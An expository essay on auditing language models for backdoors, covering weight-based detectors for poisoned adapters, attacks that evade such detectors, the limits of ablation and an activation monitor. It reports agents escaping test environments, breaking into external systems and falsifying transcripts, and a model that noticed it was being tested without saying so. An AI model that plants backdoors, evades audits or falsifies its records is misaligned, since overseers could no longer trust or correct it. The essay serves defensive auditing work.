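One study fitted a classifier to 500 adapters labelled as clean or poisoned and tested it on 50 clean and 50 poisoned ones, separately for each of three base models. The classifier made no errors and did not require running a model. With only 50 clean test adapters per model, though, the result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6 per cent. The training and test adapters also used the same two types of trigger, so it is unknown whether the classifier would recognise a third.

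The norm was the weakest of the five statistics, with an average AUC of only 0.57 to 0.61 when used alone, compared with 0.75 to 0.83 for the largest singular value's share. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), however, found that simple norm statistics perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters in one group for a Qwen model. An adapter's norm also depends on ordinary training choices such as the learning rate, so a threshold that works for one collection may fail for another.

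Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tested a detector against a supplier who knows about it and tries to evade it, which neither Bulut nor Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did. Using only weights, Khilar's method recovered a token of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. When the supplier adapted to the method, it recovered none in 16 models, and in at least eight of those the backdoor still worked every time. Khilar concludes that if a detector chooses where to look by the size of the suspect's weights, the supplier can control where it looks. More generally, Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect certain planted behaviours in some kinds of model, even with full access to the weights.

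### Giving raw weights to a language model

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (November 2026), Ahmed tested whether a language model can interpret weights without a script to summarise them. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of small image classifiers as plain text, about 125,000 numbers per classifier. The model had no tools and couldn't run the classifiers. It had to identify the training images and, in some tests, the meaning of each output.

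The audit's local arithmetic was mostly accurate. Using stored averages, the audit showed that one network had stopped after about three training steps. It also showed that, in a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photograph dataset, the signs of the final weights divide the ten outputs into vehicles and animals.

Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs, which affects neither the network's accuracy nor the structure of its weights. Claude found the two groups in their new positions but named the outputs as if they were still in the usual order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly.

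Claude made a similar mistake with a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy. It correctly noticed that a feature for dark green favoured output 4. That output stood for trees, but Claude called it "frog" and concluded, with 70 per cent confidence, that the network had been trained on photographs of animals.

Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, and following 125,000 weights by hand in a single answer may be impossible for any reader. A language model with tools might do much better. But the errors show that an audit can report a real pattern in the weights and misinterpret it. A correct answer can also mislead, because a language model may recognise a famous dataset from the number of outputs without understanding the weights.

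Comparing two versions of a model seems easier than judging one alone. In an earlier pilot that Bulut describes, a language model given weights and analysis tools picked the backdoored member of a pair in all 17 cases. When it judged models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones. It often found the altered output but didn't call it a backdoor unless it also found the trigger.

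### What interventions miss

Ablation and patching can also mislead, because they can miss components that are active only on rare prompts. Suppose a hidden behaviour has a trigger that appears in one of every million prompts (a secret phrase would be much rarer). A test on 10,000 random prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of including it. If the components behind the behaviour are inactive without the trigger, setting them to zero on the other prompts changes nothing, and the auditor would wrongly classify them as unimportant.

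Tests can also miss behaviour that has no secret trigger. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed any sign of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no solution within the rules. To run such a test before release, an evaluator would have had to imagine that situation.

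An advantage of reading weights is that an auditor doesn't have to guess which situation triggers a behavior. Bulut's page revealed a redirect even though it didn't contain the trigger. Pearce and colleagues similarly found the image-edge flaw in their bilinear network.

### Combining the two

An audit can use weights to decide where to look and interventions to measure what the suspects do:

1. Compare the model with its earlier version and, if possible, with clean models trained in the same way. Rank components with scores that rescaling doesn't change, and rank connections to gates, values and attention separately.
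2. Run the model in isolation on inputs that resemble its intended use, and multiply the weights by the activations. List highly ranked components that are never active as untested.
3. Ablate or patch the active suspects, both singly and in groups. Do the same to random groups of the same size from the same layers.
4. Ablate a random sample of low-ranked components to estimate how many important ones the ranking missed.
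5. Report which inputs, replacement values and output measures the conclusions depend on.

For example, suppose a model has 10,000 components and an auditor uses the ranking to select 100 for testing. Of these 100, 30 are active on a set of 5,000 prompts. Ablating those 30 together reduces the rate of an unwanted answer from 40 to 8 per cent, while ablating matched random groups leaves it between 37 and 41 per cent. The auditor also ablates 300 randomly chosen low-ranked components one at a time and finds no effect.

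The auditor can report that the 30 components, as a group, strongly influence this answer on these prompts, but not whether the other 70 suspected components do. With 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 1 per cent of the 9,900 low-ranked components have a detectable effect when ablated alone, but that could still be nearly 99 components. The low-ranked components could also include backups, which may show no effect when ablated alone.

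Screening by weights also produces many false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 updates contain a backdoor, and a detector catches 85 per cent of backdoored updates and wrongly flags 2.2 per cent of clean ones, the rates Bulut measured for fully trained models. It would flag eight or nine of the backdoored updates and about 220 clean ones, so only about one flag in 27 would be correct. The flags would still help an auditor decide which updates to examine, because they reduce 10,000 candidates to about 230, but they would be a poor basis for accusing a supplier.

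If running the model is safe, auditors have little reason to wait until the weight analysis is finished. Bulut's twelve runs took very little computation and revealed more backdoors than the weight analysis did.

### What auditors can get access to

This procedure requires the weights, a way to run the model and permission to change its activations. Outside investigators may have none of these. In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, according to the summary of METR's report in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026).

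The investigators couldn't query the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun a prompt or ablate a component. The agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, so the transcripts weren't fully reliable. The falsifications METR found were all small, but it couldn't rule out that it had missed more convincing ones.

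Auditors had far more information in an exercise that Anthropic organised. One team trained a model with a hidden objective, and four other teams received the model and a representative part of its training data. Training data is a better guide to which inputs to test than the weights or a transcript of one incident.

Some developers' interpretability teams have changed what they study. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining models by breaking them into components. It now prioritizes research that could help with safety within about 18 months, including methods that monitor a model's activations directly. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring their text may reveal less. Google DeepMind's team had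 described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool for reading activations. One language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped Anthropic's auditors find cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. Unlike a weight audit, this kind of monitoring can respond to a trigger the first time someone uses it, but only if the monitoring is already in place.
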